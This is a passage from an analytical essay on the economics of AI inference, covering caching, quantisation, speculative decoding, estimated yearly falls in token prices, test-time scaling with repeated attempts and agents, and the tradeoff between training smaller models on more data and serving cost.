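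Agents strain the cache most because they read a lot of text and return to it many times. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations can overflow the chip's own memory, so operators move parts of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Fetching the cache again takes time but saves a great deal of arithmetic, and providers pass part of the saving on to customers. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for *The Price of Progress*, cached text cost roughly a tenth as much per token as other text.

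### Using fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the example model needs 200 gigabytes, too much for the memory of one GB200 chip, and each transfer would take 25 milliseconds. At four bits, it needs 50 gigabytes and each transfer takes 6.25 milliseconds. Quantising the cache likewise reduces the memory traffic that grows with the number of users. Epoch AI assumes eight bits for Kimi's cache and four for its parameters.

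Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, known as quantisation, introduces rounding error, which can make answers worse. An operator can quantise a finished model without retraining it, but at four bits developers often train the model to tolerate the rounding, as DeepSeek did for V4 during post-training. Using fewer bits always reduces the amount of data to move, but it speeds up arithmetic only on chips built to calculate at that precision.

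### Drafting tokens and checking them together

A model normally has to finish one token before starting the next, which leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Speculative decoding uses that capacity to check several tokens at once. A small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This takes hardly longer than generating one token because the chip moves the large model's parameters only once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If it accepts them all, it adds one more. Answer quality doesn't suffer because the large model checks or generates every token.

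Let g be the number of guesses and a the chance that the large model accepts each one. A check always produces at least one token. It produces a second if the first guess is right, which has probability a, and a third if the first two are right, which has probability a². The expected number of tokens per check is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. A worse draft model with a = 0.6 gives 2.3. Longer drafts help less and less, because one wrong guess means discarding every guess after it. Doubling g to 8 with a = 0.8 raises the result only to 4.3, and the average can never exceed 1 / (1 − a) = 5, however long the draft. The formula assumes every guess is equally likely to succeed, but some stretches of real text are easier to predict than others.

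In the example, the large model does the arithmetic for five tokens to produce an average of 3.4, or about 50% more arithmetic per token produced. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time when the chip is waiting on memory. If a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy, speculative decoding makes the system about a third slower. Batching and speculative decoding use the same spare capacity, so multiplying their separate gains would overstate their combined gain.

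Epoch AI estimates that current versions of drafting make writing about three times as fast for a batch of a given size. A whole request is 1.6 to 2 times as fast, because drafting doesn't speed up reading. Developers increasingly build drafting into the large model itself as extra output layers, which they have to train.

### Which savings run out

| Method | What it saves | What it costs | Where it stops | New training |
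|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Transfers of parameters | Slower answers for each user | When arithmetic units are fully busy | None |
| Key-value cache | Repeated processing of earlier text | Memory, and traffic to read it | Already avoids nearly all of the repetition | None |
| Smaller cache by design | Memory and traffic per user | More arithmetic, or some loss of quality | When the parameters dominate the traffic | Usually pre-training |
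| Quantisation | Bytes per number | Rounding errors | One bit per number | None, or a short period of post-training |
| Speculative decoding | Passes through the large model | Extra arithmetic | 1 / (1 − a) tokens per pass | A draft model or extra layers |

Byrnes argues that optimisations like quantisation and speculative decoding can't sustain an exponential trend, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't have less than one bit. Epoch AI's figures suggest that raising the use of memory bandwidth from 30% to 100% and cutting parameters from four bits to one would together make transfers about 13 times as fast. With a threefold improvement each year, that gain would be used up in less than two and a half years, and nobody expects to reach either limit in practice.

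Software has to be tuned again for each new generation of chips. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats Nvidia's claim that updates to its inference software made GB200 chips up to five times as fast in four months for services that need quick responses. Nvidia has an interest in the figure, and "up to" means it is the best case. Still, the gain is about what Byrnes would expect soon after a launch. He guesses that tuning can bring up to a 20-fold improvement over a hasty first version, but perhaps only threefold once engineers have spent many months on the easy improvements. Each time the chips change, tuning recovers speed that the new chips' higher peak speed already includes, so counting both would count the same gain twice.

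How much each method helps also depends on the model and the task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' needs for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity vary widely with the task, the attention design and the level of quantisation. Researchers therefore can't calculate a yearly rate for "inference efficiency" by adding up engineering gains, and have turned to prices instead.

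### Using open models to strip out profit margins

*The Price of Progress* has the most careful estimate. Gundlach and colleagues took token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 from archived Artificial Analysis pages, using the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the price of the whole test and allows for models that write longer answers. They then fitted this equation:

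ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here s is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. The middle term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ is the trend in price at a fixed score. That price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results use only models on the frontier, leaving out any that an earlier model beat on both score and price.

For frontier models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond science questions and 11.7-fold a year on problems modelled on the AIME mathematics competition. The paper summarizes this as 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall could come from companies accepting lower margins, which they can do only until prices reach their costs.

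Open-weight models offer a way to remove this effect, because any company can download one and sell access to it, and competition should push the price close to the cost of running it. A closed model has a single owner that can charge more. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 roughly at cost. At the time, Kimi's output tokens were 7.5 times cheaper than GPT-5.5's. If the guess is right, GPT-5.5 cost only about four times as much to run as Kimi.

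Among open-weight models on the frontier, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, so they divided these rates by 1.43. The results, 3.2 and 3.3, are the source of the claim that algorithms make inference about three times as efficient each year.

| Benchmark and models | Data points | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | After removing hardware gains |
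|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond, open-weight frontier | 35 | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× | 3.2× |
| GPQA Diamond, all open-weight | 72 | 1.2× | 0.6–2.4× | 0.85× |
| Mathematics, frontier | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 8.2× |
| Mathematics, open-weight frontier | 30 | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3× | 3.3× |
| Mathematics, all open-weight | 55 | 2.7× | 1.4–5.2× | 1.9× |
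| Software engineering, frontier | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 3.3× |

The data are thin. After the hardware adjustment, the interval for open-weight frontier models on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold. The sample also has fewer models than data points, because a model counts again each time its price changes. The full GPQA sample of 138 prices covers only 93 models. The software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had too few open-weight models to give any result, and its interval for all models includes the possibility that prices rose.

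The choice of models matters even more. With every open-weight model included, the GPQA price fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that many of these models were built for other goals, such as speed or different skills. The threefold figure describes the best of a selected group. That is useful to a customer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it doesn't show how fast a typical open-weight model improved.

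Open-weight prices are also an imperfect guide to cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted in an earlier analysis that the developers of open models often charge much more than other companies do for the same model, and that providers trade price against speed. Using the lowest price reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. The researchers dealt with hardware more neatly by comparing the prices of older and newer models at about the same date, when providers were running all of them on current chips. Their estimates for open-weight models were 3- to 4-fold a year with a regression, and about 12-fold a year when they grouped models by score and followed the cheapest in each group. The rates from the two methods differ as much as the rates for open and closed models do.

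### Why other estimates are much higher

Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and colleagues published a far wider range in 2025, from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. The range reflects variation across tasks and score levels rather than uncertainty about the typical rate.

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their figures are lower than those of Cottier's team. Cottier's team tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Its data went back to April 2023 and so included early price cuts in a new market. It also had just over a tenth as many models for each benchmark, and a trend drawn through a few record-setting models can be very steep.

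Both teams found that prices fell fastest at the highest levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of achieving the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a similar pattern over time when they tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average, but the rate slowed from 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

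In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall so steeply at first because the first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium until rivals catch up. That would explain why the rate of decline after two years is close to the one Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models, which never carried much of a premium. Engineering could also produce this pattern if the first model to reach a new level is usually large and inefficient.

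Costs appear to have fallen at least as fast recently. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task to find that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Cost per task accounts for the length of answers, but it also reflects profit margins and better chips. Margins were under pressure, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks.

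Prices could also rise while efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. If demand for large models grows faster than the supply of chips, providers can charge more per token even as each token costs them less to produce. An analyst who relied on prices would then wrongly conclude that inference had become less efficient.

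Although a given level of performance became cheaper, the average price of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose in Gundlach's data, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. For some models, one run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

### Small models trained on large ones

The threefold figure includes savings from making each token of a given model cheaper, with the methods described above, and from switching to a model that needs fewer active parameters for the same score. Gundlach and colleagues treat both as algorithmic progress because both lower the price of reaching that score.

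Byrnes accepts the estimate but thinks the second change explains most of it, with distillation as the main cause. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, which then pass scores that used to require a larger model. On this view, prices keep falling mainly because developers keep building better large models, and more efficient ways to run models contribute little.

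A reader of the post objected that distillation should give a single gain, when developers first adopt it, and that it has contributed nothing new if Google's small Gemini models stay the same distance behind its large ones from one generation to the next. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distils an older version of Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer, better version into one with 40 billion. The better teacher could make up for the smaller size, so that both models score the same. The smaller model would then need 2.5 times less arithmetic per token, although the distillation method hasn't changed. The reader accepted this for models of a fixed size, and argued that it should count as an improvement in data.

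The reply shows that a one-time invention can keep lowering prices, much as the Transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute. It doesn't show that distillation is the main cause. Gundlach's earlier analysis separated the number of active parameters needed for a given score from the cost per parameter. It found that the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for high-scoring models, which fits Byrnes's view. But overtraining, mixture-of-experts designs and better data also reduce the number of active parameters, and we can't separate their effects from distillation's using the price data. Developers of closed models rarely say how they trained their smaller ones, so we can only guess how much of the fall in price comes from distillation.

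### Chips improve faster at inference than FLOP suggest

The hardware adjustment is the weakest step in calculating the threefold figure. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of chip performance falls 30% a year. Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Using that estimate barely changes the result, since 4.6 divided by 1.49 is 3.1. A larger problem is that both figures measure arithmetic performance, while generation speed depends mostly on memory.

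*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their combined capacity to run agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold, while their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate uses an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

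According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Total capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Most of the growth came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents. By this measure, a GB300 chip can do eight times the work of an H200 from the previous generation, and the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, should bring a further gain of about 2.2 times.

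Both growth figures include purchases of more chips, which add capacity without making any chip more efficient, so neither measures the fall in the cost of a token. The ratio between them, 4.6 / 2.6, or about 1.8, reflects improvement in the chips for this kind of work. The index also leaves out software. In a check with the model Kimi K3, GB300 chips reached only about half the speed the index predicted.

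That ratio is still large enough to change the estimate for algorithms. If chips became 1.8 times better at inference each year than their arithmetic suggests, the remaining gain for open-weight models would fall from 3.1 to about 1.7. This correction is probably too big for *The Price of Progress*, because GPQA questions are short and depend less on memory than an agent with 262,000 tokens of text. The periods also overlap only partly. But *Intelligence per Watt*, a study of energy use, also suggests a lower figure. It found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held fixed, which Gundlach and colleagues compare to their threefold figure. That gain covers the whole period from 2023 to 2025, so it comes to about 1.8-fold a year.

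It is therefore safer to read the open-weight data as showing a two- to threefold yearly gain at a fixed score than a threefold one. Part of that gain comes from the training of smaller models. Customers can expect the price of a newly reached level of performance to fall much faster than that for a year or two, as long as providers have enough chips to keep competing on price.

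## Judging gains from spending more compute on each answer

When tokens get cheaper, customers often buy more of them per answer instead of keeping the savings, and the answers improve. Using more tokens to get better answers is called test-time scaling. It complicates estimates of progress, because when a model scores higher after writing 100 times as many tokens, the improvement may come from a better method or just from spending more on tokens.

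### Ways to spend more

The simplest way is longer reasoning, in which the model writes more intermediate steps before it answers.

An operator can also have a model answer the same question many separate times, then take the most common answer or use a checker to pick one. The checker may be an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Search methods use the checker on partial answers. In beam search, for example, the model writes several possible first steps, the checker scores them, and the model continues only from the best ones.

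An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. Several agents can work as a team, dividing up a task or criticising each other's answers.

Separate attempts at a problem can run at the same time, but each step in a chain of reasoning has to wait for the one before. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Longer reasoning used tokens more efficiently, but voting among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

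### What repeated attempts can achieve

Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 10 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. Ten times the compute therefore appears to raise the success rate from 20% to 89%.

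Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger batch. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the usual method to the paper on Codex, an early coding model. It generates n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the batch include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

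Both formulas count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the ten answers at random is still right only 20% of the time. A vote helps when the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose the wrong one.

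The first formula also overstates the gain when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of a test's problems 39% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The average is still 20%, but ten attempts solve 99% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 54% overall, instead of the 89% the formula gives with p = 0.2. After 100 attempts, the formula gives practically 100%, but the true figure is 82%.

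Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in the results of small open models on 128 maths problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula implies, but the average over all problems improved much more slowly because a few very hard problems made up most of the remaining failures. If values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so each halving requires about double the total number of attempts. On a single problem with p = 0.2, about every three additional attempts halve the failure rate.

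### The experiments of 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of these faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

Software tests identified the successful fixes, but the researchers had no such checker for maths word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in a maths benchmark when given 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% when given 10,000. Over the same increase in attempts, the most improved of the voting and scoring methods they tried raised its accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts never wins a vote, and the reward model seldom identified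 it either.

Brown and colleagues also compared dollar costs on SWE-bench Lite. The DeepSeek model, with five attempts per fault, solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt per fault, solved 26.7% for $51. But the cheaper model's advantage depends on using the benchmark's tests to identify a correct fix. A programmer with a new fault may have no such tests, and would then have to choose among five candidates.

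In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use a fixed amount of compute on each answer. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from high-school maths competitions. They trained one model to score each step of a solution and another to revise its own answers, then sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and new answers written from scratch worked best on harder ones.

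Choosing the mixture by difficulty gave better results with 64 attempts than independent sampling did with 256. No search method made much progress on the hardest problems. On the easiest problems, more beam search made results worse because it found solutions that the checker rated too highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps.

The fourfold saving leaves out the compute used to sort the problems by difficulty. Sorting took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest budget for answering one. Snell and colleagues excluded it for simplicity and said that a practical system would need a less compute-intensive way to judge difficulty.

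Later work made the search more effective. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a maths benchmark, given the right search method. The right method again depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

### Returns on long tasks

Agents can use far larger budgets than these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal improvements require exponentially more tokens. Tests with small budgets can also miss abilities. In AISI's suite of narrower cyber problems, models solved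 about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

Other tests have found limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) forced five models to keep working until they had used a set budget. Performance generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, which also produced the 16-fold and 60-fold catch-up estimates, finds a plateau among models from every release period. Averages can hide such limits. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that average scores on two sets of long tasks kept rising while fewer and fewer models improved.

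Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, offer a way to measure the gains from spending more compute. They gave four commercial agents 14 open-ended problems, such as making chip code run faster, with 100 million tokens per session. They then compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

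Repeated independent attempts are the baseline for judging gains from spending more compute on each answer. If one batch contains n attempts and another contains m, the best attempt overall is in the first batch with probability n / (n + m), which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points on the Elo scale. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gives a 400-point lead on any task.

Several of the agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. With larger budgets, all of them fell below that rate, and starting over then became a better use of tokens than continuing. On a packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones. The strongest human contestants, whose past entries the researchers rescored, kept improving for days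 and overtook the agents.

The best way to divide the budget also depends on the model. In *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up AI software, one long run beat several short ones with the same total chip time in nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three of them.

### Telling spending from efficiency

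On a graph of score against compute per answer, using more tokens moves a system along its curve, while a method that uses tokens better shifts the curve upwards. Only the shift is an efficiency gain. A higher score that takes 100 times as many tokens is not an efficiency gain, just as a better model that takes more training compute is not.

Suppose the running example gets these invented scores with two ways of reasoning:

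| Tokens per answer | Inference FLOP | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 50 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 60 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 70 | 75 |

An announcement might compare an old method at 1,000 tokens with a new one at 100,000 and report a 25-point gain. If the old method gains 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the extra tokens account for 20 of those points and the new method for five. The old method would need 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times as many tokens to gain those five points, so the new method is about 3.2 times as efficient. Crediting all 25 points to the new method would give a factor of 10^(25/10), or about 316.

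Testing for an efficiency gain means giving the old system the same total compute budget as the new one and letting it use that budget as well as it can. If the new system still scores higher, the difference is an efficiency gain. The total has to include rejected attempts, the checker's work, messages between agents and a share of any extra training. Equal token counts are a fair substitute for equal compute only when both systems run the same model. The comparison also needs more than one budget, since the system that scores higher at one budget may score lower at another.

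Sometimes the old system gains nothing from the larger budget. Reasoning training, for example, lets a model keep improving with longer answers beyond the length at which its predecessor stopped improving. The new system then passes the test at the large budget, though it may have little advantage at a small one.

Dividing an agent's budget among three sessions was an efficiency gain, at least on the packing puzzle, because it added 264 Elo points while the total stayed at 100 million tokens. With independent attempts, gaining 400 Elo points takes ten times as many tokens, so gaining 264 would take about 4.6 times as many (10^(264/400)).

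Teams of agents often do no better than a single model. In the published comparisons that *PACE* (2026) pools, teams beat a single model's one attempt in 37% of 358 cases and beat repeated attempts, usually the fairer comparison, in 24% of 360. They did well on financial research that splits into parallel parts and badly on software and planning tasks whose steps depend on each other. In one study that *PACE* covers, teams beat a single model when each question allowed only 100 tokens of reasoning, too few for the single model to finish, but did worse at 500 tokens or more.

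*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result on questions that require several linked facts, when a single agent and a team use the same number of thinking tokens. One reason, according to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), is that the model that combines the team's work can read only a limited number of messages.

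In AISI's network attack test, results improved both with larger token budgets and with newer models. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so extra tokens can't explain the rise. But the newer model may cost more per token and may have taken more compute to train, so the comparison shows better use of tokens but not how much cheaper the result became.

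Gundlach and colleagues applied a version of the test to many models at once by estimating how fast scores rose, both overall and with the price of running the benchmark held fixed. Among the frontier models used for their price estimates, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose about 3.7-fold a year overall and about twofold with price held fixed. A model that started at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second.

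Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly half of the progress on GPQA, measured on a logarithmic scale. It mattered much less in competition maths, where holding price fixed lowered the yearly trend by only about 15%. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that maths and software gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make each answer more expensive. The GPQA result also depends on which models are included. Controlling for price made no difference among the seven models that set records, but seven is too few for the regression to reliably separate the effect of rising prices from that of time.

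### A bill that comes with every answer

Toby Ord thinks that using more compute on each answer changes the economics of AI, because it adds to the cost of every use instead of the one-off cost of training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he considers a new model that needs 100 times as much inference compute per task. The chips that trained it could run only 1% as many copies of it as of an equally capable model that gained its ability from pre-training. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people.

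His evidence that this is already happening includes the comparison of two Claude models described earlier, in which most of the improvement came with much longer answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of his argument, adds that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Price data also support his view. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

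Ord also sees an advantage in adding compute answer by answer, because users can choose where to use it. They might use 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep maths problem and no extra on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-trained model needs more compute for every answer. Ord expects the extra compute to help most where someone can check the answer objectively, as Brown and colleagues' maths results would suggest.

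Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are often expensive to use at first but doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of fivefold per year. In Gundlach's data on competition maths, models costing $0.10 per run matched what $1 models had achieved about three months before.

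Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, which matches the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. It objects that Ord's work on the rising cost of agents looks only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so misses how cheap the same ability later becomes. Costs can also be higher because the task is larger. Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that even the initial cost should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work.

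If the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a hundredfold increase disappears in two to three years. Ord's burden is temporary for someone who needs today's best ability and can wait that long, but someone who wants the best available model every year will keep paying it, because new abilities will be expensive too. In measuring progress, the hundredfold increase counts as spending in the year someone pays it, and only the part of the later fall in cost that comes from better methods counts as an efficiency gain.

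The fall may also be slower outside benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that small models distilled from large ones seem more brittle than their scores suggest, and that below some size a model probably can't be a capable general agent, however well its developers train it. If so, the work that takes the most tokens, such as long agent tasks, could stay expensive for longer than the maths results suggest.

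## Choosing between training compute and inference compute

Developers set much of a model's running cost when they choose its size, before training, because each token takes about 2N FLOP at inference, where N is the number of parameters. A developer who expects heavy use can use more compute in training to get a smaller model that is just as good, while one who expects light use can train less and make up for it with more compute per answer. Which option is cheaper depends on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training, and on how many tokens the model will process.

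### A smaller model trained on more text

The Chinchilla formula for prediction loss, which appeared earlier with added terms for the passage of time, shows how data can replace parameters:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data from 240 of the original training runs, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

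With these constants, a model half the size of the running example can match its loss:

1. For 100 billion parameters, A / N^α is 0.07199. For 2 trillion tokens, B / D^β is 0.06599. The loss above E is therefore 0.13798.
2. For 50 billion parameters, A / N^α rises to 0.09161, which leaves 0.04637 for the data term.
3. Solving B / D^β = 0.04637 gives D = 5.25 trillion tokens.

Training the smaller model takes 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 5.25 × 10¹², or about 1.58 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 31% more than the 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the larger model. The smaller model then uses 10¹¹ fewer FLOP per token served, which offsets the extra training compute after about 3.75 trillion tokens. After 100 trillion tokens, which a popular model can pass within weeks, the net saving is eight times the larger model's pre-training compute.

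The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the price of shrinking rises:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Tokens served before it beats the 100-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 1× | – |
| 70 billion | 3.1 trillion | 44 | 1.07× | 1.4 trillion |
| 50 billion | 5.25 trillion | 105 | 1.31× | 3.75 trillion |
| 30 billion | 20 trillion | 660 | 3× | 17 trillion |
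| 20 billion | 210 trillion | 10,600 | 21× | 150 trillion |

Below about 15 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds 0.138, so no amount of text would be enough.

These results depend heavily on the constants. With the constants the Chinchilla team originally published, the 50-billion-parameter model needs only 3.6 trillion tokens and takes 9% less compute to train than the larger one, so it would be the better choice even without any inference. But those constants imply an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the contradiction mainly to fitting software that stopped too early, and their own constants give an ideal of about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice. The individual constants remain uncertain, though, and the standard error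 of B is 1,293, more than half its value.

### How far overtraining can go

The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across this range, though only the smallest model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size can never match the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model. But when the researchers fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much additional text would help. The table's 50-billion-parameter model is at the edge of that range, and its two smaller models are far outside it.

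Developers may also run out of text. The 20-billion-parameter model needs nearly as many tokens as Mohri and colleagues estimate all of Common Crawl contains. A developer could repeat text, but Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the Chinchilla formula doesn't distinguish repeated tokens from new ones. In the experiments for *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), larger models that made fewer passes through a fixed supply of text did best. A shortage of text therefore pushes developers back towards bigger models.

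The case for a small model is stronger when measured in money than in FLOP, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues considered a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters that serves 2 trillion tokens. Over its lifetime, it uses 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative of equal quality but costs 36% more. These figures assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% in generation, and they use the original Chinchilla constants, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

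Developers have moved a long way toward training smaller models on more data. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3-70B, 400 for DeepSeek-V3 and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B, counting only active parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 670. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts some frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. It gives reinforcement learning as a second reason to use smaller models, since they also generate practice attempts with less compute.

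Tokens per parameter are easy to confuse with multiples of the recommended ratio. Llama 2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is 286 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended 20, but Roberts and colleagues describe it as about 290 times the recommendation.

Overtraining also distorts measures of progress that count only training compute. By such a measure, the 50-billion-parameter model is 24% less efficient than the one it replaces, although it does the same work with half the inference compute.

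### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is another way to make a small model good. In the version that developers use during pre-training, it works like this:

1. The developer trains a large model, the teacher, or takes one that already exists.
2. The teacher reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "she poured the", it might give "tea" 50%, "coffee" 30% and "piano" almost nothing.
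3. The smaller model, the student, reads the same text and makes its own predictions.
4. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

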